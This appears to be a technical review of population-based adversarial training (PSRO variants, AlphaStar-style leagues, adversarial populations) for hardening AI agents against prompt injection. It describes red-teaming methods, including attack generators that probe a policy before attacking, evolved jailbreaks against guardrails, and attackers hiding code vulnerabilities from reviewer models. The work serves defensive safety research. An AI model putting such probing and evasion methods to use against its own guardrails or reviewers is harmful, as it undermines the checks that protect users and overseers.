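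Even with exact responses, the algorithm can take far too long. In rock-paper-scissors, it has to find all three options because the equilibrium uses all of them. In larger games, it can need exponentially many rounds, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. For games written as a tree of moves, like poker, their proof assumes that an adversary chooses whenever there are several equilibria or best responses. For games in which players see only part of a changing situation, the result holds however the algorithm breaks ties. A web agent's task resembles the second kind, but the theorem concerns specially constructed games and can't be used to predict how a real agent would behave.

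A second result shows that better weights can't remove the problem if they are computed from the payoff table alone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for every rule that computes weights this way, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or adds every strategy before it does. With 100 strategies, that can take 99 rounds. In some of those games a single strategy is an equilibrium by itself, and a rule with access to the full game would find it within three rounds. The table contains no information about attacks that haven't been generated yet, so a response that does very well in the restricted game may be nearly worthless in the full one.

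### When the latest solution is worse or the search is weak

A policy can become less safe with more rounds. Suppose the email and web run starts with "guard both" instead, against a generator that has only the email attack. The policy's exploitability is zero. But the best response to email attacks is "guard email", which fails 20% of the time, compared with 30% for "guard both". "Guard email" joins the population and receives all the weight, so exploitability rises to 50 points. In the next round the generator adds the web attack, the weight returns to "guard both", and exploitability falls back to zero. A developer who stopped after the second round would release a worse policy than the one they started with.

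More seriously, a weak response can make the algorithm stop too early. In round 1 of the original run, the generator has to discover the web attack. If its training fails, neither side finds a gain, and the stopping rule ends the run. The payoff table then shows an attack success rate of 20%, although an attacker who tried a web page would succeed 80% of the time. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for a solution that nobody could improve with the resources available.

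The original cyclic adversary in Go needed several hundred GPU-days before it made much progress, so developers running PSRO with a smaller compute budget for each response would have concluded that KataGo was safe. Before trusting the stopping rule, developers should train several generators from different starting points and give the last ones a much larger budget than usual.

### What the payoff table costs

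Suppose a developer has saved 20 generators and 20 policies and runs 200 episodes for each pairing. The table needs

$$20 \times 20 \times 200 = 80{,}000$$

rollouts. ARLAS uses 2,048 episodes in each training iteration, so this one table costs as much as 39 iterations of its training. The cost builds up gradually, because each round has to test only the new members. Going from 20 to 21 on each side adds 41 pairings, or 8,200 rollouts.

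The table is still imprecise after all those rollouts. If a cell's true attack success rate is $p$, its standard error after $n$ independent episodes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 3.5 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 200$. The standard error of the difference between two such cells is 5 points. An equilibrium solver treats every number as exact, so it may put a lot of weight on a generator whose measured success rate is high only by chance. Reducing the largest standard error to 1 point would take 2,500 episodes per cell, or a million rollouts in total. A developer could avoid many of them by running a few episodes in every cell, then adding more only where they might change the meta-strategy.

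Training the responses can take even more compute than filling the payoff table. PSRO needs a new generator every round, and training even one on the scale of GPT-Red takes a great deal of compute. Starting each generator from an earlier checkpoint avoids relearning basic skills, but the new generator may then produce the same narrow range of scenarios as its predecessor.

### Choosing which response to add

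Zhang and colleagues designed Global PSRO to get more from each new strategy. They measure a population by its *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. It can't rise when members are added. In the run that began with "guard both", the policies' contribution to population exploitability stays at zero, even while the meta-strategy is wrong.

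In each round of Global PSRO, one network learns candidate responses to several mixtures of the current population. The method then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, by training another network to attack the enlarged population. It adds the candidate that gives the lowest estimated exploitability, along with the attacker from that test. Sharing one network among the candidates reduces the computation needed.

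The researchers compared methods at the same number of game steps and averaged the results over four runs. The largest game was Goofspiel with 13 cards, in which players bid cards for prizes. The table shows estimated population exploitability.

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |
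| Anytime PSRO, which picks the mixture that is hardest to exploit | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best other method at the end | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO did better with a quarter of the steps than ordinary PSRO did with all of them. Choosing among the candidates at random made performance drop sharply, so testing them seems to be what helps. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better.

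The measurements are noisy. Global PSRO's average measured population exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 midway through training. True population exploitability can't rise, so the estimates must be off by about that much. Global PSRO's advantage at the end of training is larger than this error. The method also depends on training a good attacker for every candidate, which is the step that takes the most compute for a language-model agent.

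### Training both responses from the same episodes

Ordinary PSRO runs separate episodes to train each side's response. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, run the two meta-strategies against each other once and train both new responses on the same data. In a two-player game, this halves the number of training episodes.

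The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker and failed in Leduc poker, where exploitability stopped falling. The record contained only situations that the old strategies produced, so it couldn't show what would happen if a player tried something new. A record of prompt injections likewise doesn't show how the policy would react to an attack that no saved generator writes.

The best remedy tested lets the unfinished responses help collect the data. At each decision, a player follows its new response with probability $\delta$ and its old mixture otherwise. With $\delta = 0.5$, this nearly matched ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker with half the training episodes. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap. Based on the experiment's episode budgets, that takes 1.1 million episodes over 100 rounds, compared with 2 million for ordinary PSRO.

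Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that if each response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one against the altered opponents, neither player can gain more than

$$\varepsilon + 2R\delta$$

by switching when the algorithm stops, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At the setting that worked best, $\delta = 0.5$, the second term equals $R$. No player can ever gain more than $R$, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, and the case for that setting is entirely experimental.

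### Letting a language model design the weights

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for better rules for computing the meta-strategy. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tuned the rule on four small games, and the researchers then tested the rule on 14 others.

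The winning program was complicated, so they removed parts one at a time. Without its central procedure, exploitability on the test games was typically about 18 times higher. Removing some of the other parts made the test results slightly better, which suggests that the search had overfitted to the four training games. The researchers then wrote a much simpler rule, PM-PSRO. If member $k$ of a population of $K$ earns $u_k$ against the opponent's current mixture, the rule computes

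$$g_k = u_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} u_j$$

It adds up these scores over many steps. At each step, it weights members with positive totals in proportion to those totals and gives the others no weight. The final meta-strategy is the average over all steps. Exploitability on the test games was typically about 13% lower than with the complicated program. Compared with standard rules, both versions ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

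These experiments isolate the effect of the weights well because they used exact best responses and exact payoffs, in games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations. A language-model loop uses trained responses and a payoff table with errors of several points, and these results don't show whether a better weighting rule would still make a visible difference under those conditions.

### Writing the responses as code

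*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new strategy as a program. The model receives the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current meta-strategy or a summary of that code. Each strategy is commented code, so people can read how it works.

The researchers compared three ways of getting a response from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. The table shows the largest average loss to any of three test opponents, which in every case was to a near-equilibrium player.

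| How PSRO gets its responses | Worst average loss per match |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Language model, one attempt | 19.6 |
| Language model, revising after a poor result | 9.8 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 4.4 |

The three language-model versions differ only in how hard they search for a response, and a stronger search cut the worst loss by more than three quarters. However, testing against three opponents can't establish true exploitability, because another opponent might beat these programs by more. The language model's training data also probably included text about poker, an advantage the reinforcement learning agent lacked.

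Knowing the opponents mattered even more in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where the researchers tested strategies against 43 hand-written programs. A model that wrote its strategy in one attempt had a worst average loss of 67 points over 1,000 throws with descriptions of the current opponents and 614 without them. For an adversarial training loop, these results favor first building a generator that can study the policy and revise its attacks, and then refining the rule for the weights.

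### The Red Teaming Game

PSRO's ideas reached language-model safety in 2023 with *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, by Ma, Yang and colleagues. The paper treated red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, as a game between an attacking model and a chat model. It was a response to attackers trained against a fixed target. In one earlier experiment it cites, 54.7% of such an attacker's questions were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing.

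The Red Teaming Game has two levels. At the lower level, a model chooses the words of a single message. At the upper level, each message is a move in a conversation, so an attack that fails in the first message can still succeed later. The solver keeps a population of attackers, finds strong mixtures using equilibrium calculations and fictitious play, and trains new models against those mixtures. It also rewards attackers for differing from one another, since equilibrium weights alone don't stop several of them from learning the same attack.

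Ma and colleagues report that the attackers found varied, indirect ways to break several chat models. They also report that the game has the spinning-top shape described earlier, which they take as a reason to train against a population. The work is an early demonstration of using PSRO to organize a contest between language models. It covers conversations, where the harm is in the text of an answer, and its attackers cannot alter web pages or tool results.

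### Evolving problems and the programs that solve them

A more recent experiment, outside security, is closer to a scenario generator. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, January 2026) used PSRO to improve programs for three classic planning problems: packing items into bins, finding a short tour of many cities, and routing delivery vehicles. A language model writes the programs for both sides, which are solvers and generators of problems on which the solvers do badly. Each round follows PSRO's steps, with a payoff table and equilibrium weights.

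The generator's reward avoids the impossible scenarios discussed earlier. If a solver's result on problem $x$ costs $V(s,x)$ and a reference solution or bound costs $v^*(x)$, the generator earns

$$\frac{V(s,x) - v^*(x)}{v^*(x)}$$

This is a form of regret, since the generator gets little reward for a problem on which every solver does badly. For hard problems, the reference may be only a bound that no solution can reach, and the generator could then get reward for problems where the bound is loose.

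In one bin-packing run, the generators' meta-strategy settled mostly on a program whose items seemed easy to pack at first but left many unusable spaces. The next solver learned to consider the leftover space before placing an item. The table shows the average gap to the reference for solvers from this process and for solvers that the same search method produced using a fixed source of problems.

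| Test problems | Fixed source | Co-evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Bins, same kind as the fixed source | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bins, hard set arriving in order of size | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Tours, same kind as the fixed source | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Tours, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40% | 1.43% |
| Vehicle routes, most varied set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

On the hard bin-packing set, the solver trained on a fixed source did no better than simple textbook rules. Co-evolution greatly reduced the gap without hurting results on familiar problems, perhaps partly because some familiar problems stayed in the training mix. It also kept its advantage when both methods had the same time.

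Ke and colleagues ran two further comparisons on the tour problem. One trained solvers on a richer fixed mixture of problems, and the other trained a solver and a generator against each other while keeping only the latest version of each. Both improved on the fixed source but did worse than the full method, especially on large problems. All the versions used the same search method, so the results are useful evidence for keeping a population. They don't separate the value of storing old opponents from the value of equilibrium weights, because no version kept the old opponents and weighted them equally.

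### Tool-using agents

None of these language-model experiments trains an agent that reads outside content and acts through tools. ARLAS trains such an agent against a population, but it is not PSRO, because it samples old generators with equal probability instead of computing weights from a payoff table. Its gains are therefore not evidence for or against using equilibrium weights.

A direct test would train two policies on the same web tasks and saved generators, one with equal weights on the generators and the other with equilibrium weights plus a minimum share for every generator. With five generators and five policies, a payoff table with 200 episodes per pairing needs only 5,000 rollouts. Training a new generator against each finished policy, with the same budget, could then show which policy is harder to exploit.

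## Leagues and populations with assigned roles

A *league* combines a pool of past checkpoints with agents trained specifically to find new strategies. Its main agents learn to do well against every member, while others specialize in beating particular opponents and may lose to all the rest. The historical model is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) chose this design because StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles, and ordinary self-play can cycle through them indefinitely.

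### AlphaStar's three roles

Every agent in the league began as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players from recorded games. Twelve agents then trained in parallel for 44 days. Three were *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races (factions with their own units), which later played the public. Three were *main exploiters*, which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. The other six were *league exploiters*, which looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

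| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or sometimes their older versions while it wins less than 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
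| League exploiter | All frozen players | After beating every frozen player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

A reset returns an exploiter to the imitation network, so it starts again from ordinary human play and may find a different weakness. Without the reset, it would probably keep refining its last strategy. A frozen copy from before the reset stays in the league, so the main agents keep facing the old strategy. Exploiters don't have to be robust themselves, because nobody plans to release them.

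### Prioritized sampling

By the end of training the league held almost 900 players, and the main agents beat many of the older ones nearly every time. Sampling them equally would waste most of the games. AlphaStar instead uses *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If the learning agent beats frozen opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it plays $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

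where the sum runs over all candidate opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games, and a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues argue that equal sampling lets an agent ignore a rare but strong counter-strategy, since losing to it every time barely changes the average. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, they use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favors evenly matched opponents.

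Suppose a safety policy resists three stored generators 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The table shows each generator's share of the training tasks.

| Weighting | Resisted 90% | Resisted 50% | Resisted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $1-x$ | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The last formula is the same as the learnability score for training levels and has the same drawback of giving no tasks to a generator that always wins. Weighting by $1-x$ gives that generator the largest share, but GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A developer could start with $x(1-x)$ and switch to $1-x$ once the policy resists every generator some of the time. Large values of $p$ are also risky because even squaring the weights restarted the cycle in the email and web game.

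### Forgetting and exploitability in the ablations

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and at most 10 billion training steps. They first trained main agents alone and varied the method for choosing opponents. Their proxy for forgetting was the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They measured playing strength by Elo rating against a separate set of test agents.

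| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that played only its latest version was almost as strong as the best one, but it won only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against. Its rating alone would not have shown this forgetting. Playing only past versions prevented the forgetting but left the agent much weaker after the same number of steps. Prioritizing some past versions over others made the agent stronger without changing forgetting much, so keeping old opponents seems to prevent forgetting however they are weighted.

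The second experiment added the exploiters. *Relative population performance* compares two whole leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture of members. A high score means a league has a mixture that beats the other league and is hard to exploit in return.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
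| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Both additions helped, but the scores overstate what a developer would gain from releasing a single agent. The population score counts the exploiters as players, so part of the increase comes from them and not from a more robust main agent. The Elo ratings measure the main agent, but the test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full league run, which favors agents that trained against league exploiters. The exploiters also have to be trained, so if every agent trained for the same number of steps, the full one-race league used four times as much training as a main agent alone.

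The full run offers separate evidence that the division of labor worked. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players of one race, where each player wins at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters may have outnumbered main agents, but even if main agents made up just a tenth of the players, chance would produce about 3,000 cycles among them. The main agents therefore mostly improved rather than cycling as the exploiters did.

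AlphaStar's evaluation did not include the hardest test of robustness, which is to train a new adversary with a large budget against the frozen final agents. Main exploiters did become less successful against the main agents as those agents improved, which is encouraging, but each exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps before its reset. The online matches are also inconclusive because, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, anonymous play doesn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent in repeated games.

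### The same roles in safety training

In StarCraft, an exploiter is the same kind of player as the agent it attacks. In safety training, scenario generators fill the role of the exploiters, and the policy that the developer plans to release fills the role of the main agent. Language-model researchers have tried several of these roles separately.

| Role | Job | Tried with tool-using agents? |
|---|---|---|
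| Deployable policy | Resist current and stored generators while doing its tasks | Yes, in ARLAS and by Zhang and colleagues |
| Generator for the latest policy | Find new weaknesses in the newest version, then restart | Partly: the ARLAS generator attacks only the newest policy but never restarts |
| Generator for the whole population | Find attacks that work on many policy versions | Partly: GPT-Red and Zhang and colleagues' generator train against several policies |
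| Stored versions | Expose the return of old weaknesses | Yes, as training opponents |

The two kinds of generator are useful for finding different weaknesses. An attack that beats only the latest policy may reveal a weakness that the last update introduced, while one that beats every saved policy points to a weakness that no round of training has fixed. AlphaStar's 15% share for forgotten opponents would also work well here. Whenever a stored generator started beating a policy that once resisted it, that generator would get a reserved share of the tasks, so the policy would train on the regression. COPA's replay of weakening defenses is similar, but it uses stored answers instead of live generators.

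Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of training both sides against past opponents. They trained four versions of their system, before its final supervised stage, in which neither side, one side or both faced past opponents.

| Who trains against past opponents | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 51.7% |
| Policy only | 52.2% |
| Generator only | 52.7% |
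| Both | 54.1% |

The order is consistent with leagues helping, but the evidence is weak because each version comes from a single training run and, with 1,187 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The effect on the generator was larger. Its effective success rate against the original, untrained model was 58.2% when only the policy trained against past opponents, 63.1% when only the generator did, and 65.7% when both did. Training against a variety of policies seems to make the generator a stronger attacker, even if the resulting policy is only slightly safer.

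None of these systems combines all four roles, and none periodically restarts its generators so they search afresh. The later StarCraft paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter an explicit goal and reports that these exploiters find weaknesses far better than AlphaStar's did. GPT-Red already receives a goal for each task, and a league could go further by assigning each generator a different strategy to develop.

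### Many policies for one generator

ARLAS varies the attackers to improve the policy, while OpenAI's work on GPT-Red varied the policies to improve the attacker. In preliminary runs with a single policy, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding many policies, especially ones that resist different attacks, created an incentive to find each policy's particular weakness.

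In the email and web game, the generator has a reason to probe because policies differ in which channel they guard. Suppose half guard email and half guard web. A generator that attacks without checking succeeds 50% of the time, whichever attack it prefers. One that first sends a trial attack to find out which channel the policy guards, then attacks the other, succeeds 80% of the time. If every policy guarded email, the generator could always send web attacks and would gain nothing by probing. A large population of similar policies therefore won't help much. The policies' strength matters too, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training a generator against a relatively strong model produced attacks that worked better on models it had never seen.

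As evidence, Wallace and colleagues cite the early generator they trained against nine frozen policies. Its attacks on one policy did not always work on the others, so they conclude that it had learned to inspect each opponent and tailor its attack.

That reading is reasonable, but an attack can also fail to transfer because of its wording. A generator that relies on one strategy could use its queries to adjust the details for each policy, and its attacks might then fail against other policies just as often. Sorting the attacks by strategy would help distinguish these cases, as would running the same transfer test on a generator trained against a single policy. The paper doesn't report how many single-policy runs collapsed, how much diversity the extra policies restored, or whether policies trained on the more varied attacks became more robust. OpenAI acted on the finding by training the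 final GPT-Red against a suite of its past models up to GPT-5.5.

### Several adversaries at once

A population can also consist of several adversaries trained alongside one policy, rather than past versions, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020). The paper's example is a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. With several adversaries, another adversary can exploit a robot that compensates too confidently for one wind, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

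If $U(\theta, \phi_i)$ is the policy's expected return against adversary $i$, the aim with $n$ adversaries is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(\theta, \phi_i)$$

Each episode uses one adversary, drawn with equal probability, and only that adversary and the policy learn from that episode. Nothing in the reward makes the adversaries differ, so Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy updates to produce differences.

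The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots, where the adversary adds small forces to the robot's movements. They swapped adversaries between training runs. A policy trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three adversaries held up in most swaps. Policies could also hold up because the adversaries were weak, so the researchers also changed the friction of individual body parts, which no adversary could do. The table shows average rewards on those held-out tests over ten seeds.

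| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Going from one adversary to three helped the Hopper a great deal, the Half-Cheetah moderately and the Ant hardly at all. On the Hopper, rewards rose up to three adversaries and then tended to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect but don't prove that the decline happened because the total amount of experience was fixed, so each adversary got less training as more were added. They also can't say why the method works. The population may approximate a mixed strategy that a single adversary can't represent, or it may just raise the odds that at least one adversary is strong.

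In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train two populations of language models simultaneously. Four attackers hide known kinds of weakness in code changes, and four reviewers try to spot them. Attackers are rewarded only if the change works and a real exploit succeeds in an isolated test environment. Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the member with the lowest combined score for results and diversity, and replaces it with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two. Pahwa and colleagues adopted populations because a single attacker-reviewer pair collapsed onto one strategy and both sides stopped learning.

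On four applications not used in training, the smaller reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 5.5 points above ordinary supervised training. Learning in populations also requires fewer test runs. GRPO compares several attempts by one model, whereas this method compares attempts by different members at the same task against the same opponents. It matched the accuracy of repeated attempts by one model with half as many test runs. This gain in training efficiency doesn't show that a varied set of attackers produces a more robust reviewer.

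### A proposal from wargames

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving a population of jailbreaks against a population of guardrails. The method comes from military simulations, where Deb and other researchers evolved offensive and defensive strategies. Every offensive strategy plays every defensive one, and each strategy's fitness combines its results against all opponents. One population evolves for several generations while the other stays fixed, then the two swap. Raj and Deb report that this method has produced wargame strategies that are robust to an adapting opponent.

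For language models, the method is a plan without experiments. Its most useful feature is keeping several goals separate. An attack should succeed and be hard to detect, while a guardrail should block attacks and allow harmless requests. The method keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all of these goals, instead of adding the goals into one score. A developer could choose between a strict guardrail and a more permissive one after training.

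Raj and Deb also suggest measuring how much each side loses because of competition. In the wargames, they compare the range of trade-offs a side can reach against a cooperative opponent with the range it reaches after co-evolution. For guardrails, the same comparison would be between results with ordinary users and results against evolved attackers. It would measure how much a given set of attackers reduces usefulness.

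If the method measures fitness as a plain average, a guardrail that always fails against one attacker in 20 and never against the rest still scores 95%. AlphaStar's prioritized sampling addresses this problem. The proposal also needs a lot of compute, because every pairing in every generation requires calls to a language model instead of a lightweight simulator. Raj and Deb expect to need estimates or a sample of opponents, and they don't know whether alternation stays stable when many populations update on different schedules.

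### Compute, duplicates and shared blind spots

AlphaStar's league used 32 of Google's AI chips for each of its 12 agents over 44 days, or about 16,900 chip-days. Three quarters of that went to exploiters, which were not meant for release. *TStarBot-X* (2020) ran a smaller league of one main agent and four exploiters, consuming training data at one thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and generating it at one seventy-third. Language-model populations can save memory by sharing one base model. Each member of Pahwa and colleagues' populations is a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size, and the whole system trains on a single machine with four GPUs. Sharing the model doesn't reduce the work of running each attack and checking the result, and in their system this checking limits how fast training runs.

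A large league may also contain many near-identical generators. Suppose the earlier example's strongest generator, which the policy resists 10% of the time, has two near-duplicates in the pool. Under the $1-x$ weighting, the three together take 82% of the tasks instead of 60%, and the middle generator's share falls from 33% to 15%, even though the threat hasn't changed. Equilibrium weights computed from a payoff table avoid this, since exact copies split one generator's weight. Grouping similar generators and sampling a group first also fixes the problem and takes less computation.

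Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because no weighting of the members can produce an attack that none of them can find. Pahwa and colleagues warn that models from the same family make correlated errors, so an attacker tends to introduce the weaknesses that its reviewer is worst at noticing. Their own populations use the same frozen base model on both sides. Vinitsky and colleagues could rely on random starting weights for variety, but generators built from one pretrained model all behave nearly the same at the start.

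The variety in AlphaStar's league also came partly from human data. In the small-scale tests, a main agent that started from the imitation network but had no further human guidance reached an Elo rating of 1,020. A penalty for drifting away from human play raised this to 1,400, and rewards for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. Those two uses of human data added 520 points, compared with 284 for the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration would almost never find a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps to pay off.

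The closest equivalent for a safety league is to start some generators from attacks that human testers have found and build others on models from different developers. Jain and colleagues' results with several attacking models support the second method. A developer could also keep one model family out of training and use it to build the generator for the final test. If that generator succeeds much more often than the league's members, the league has probably missed weaknesses that its members share.
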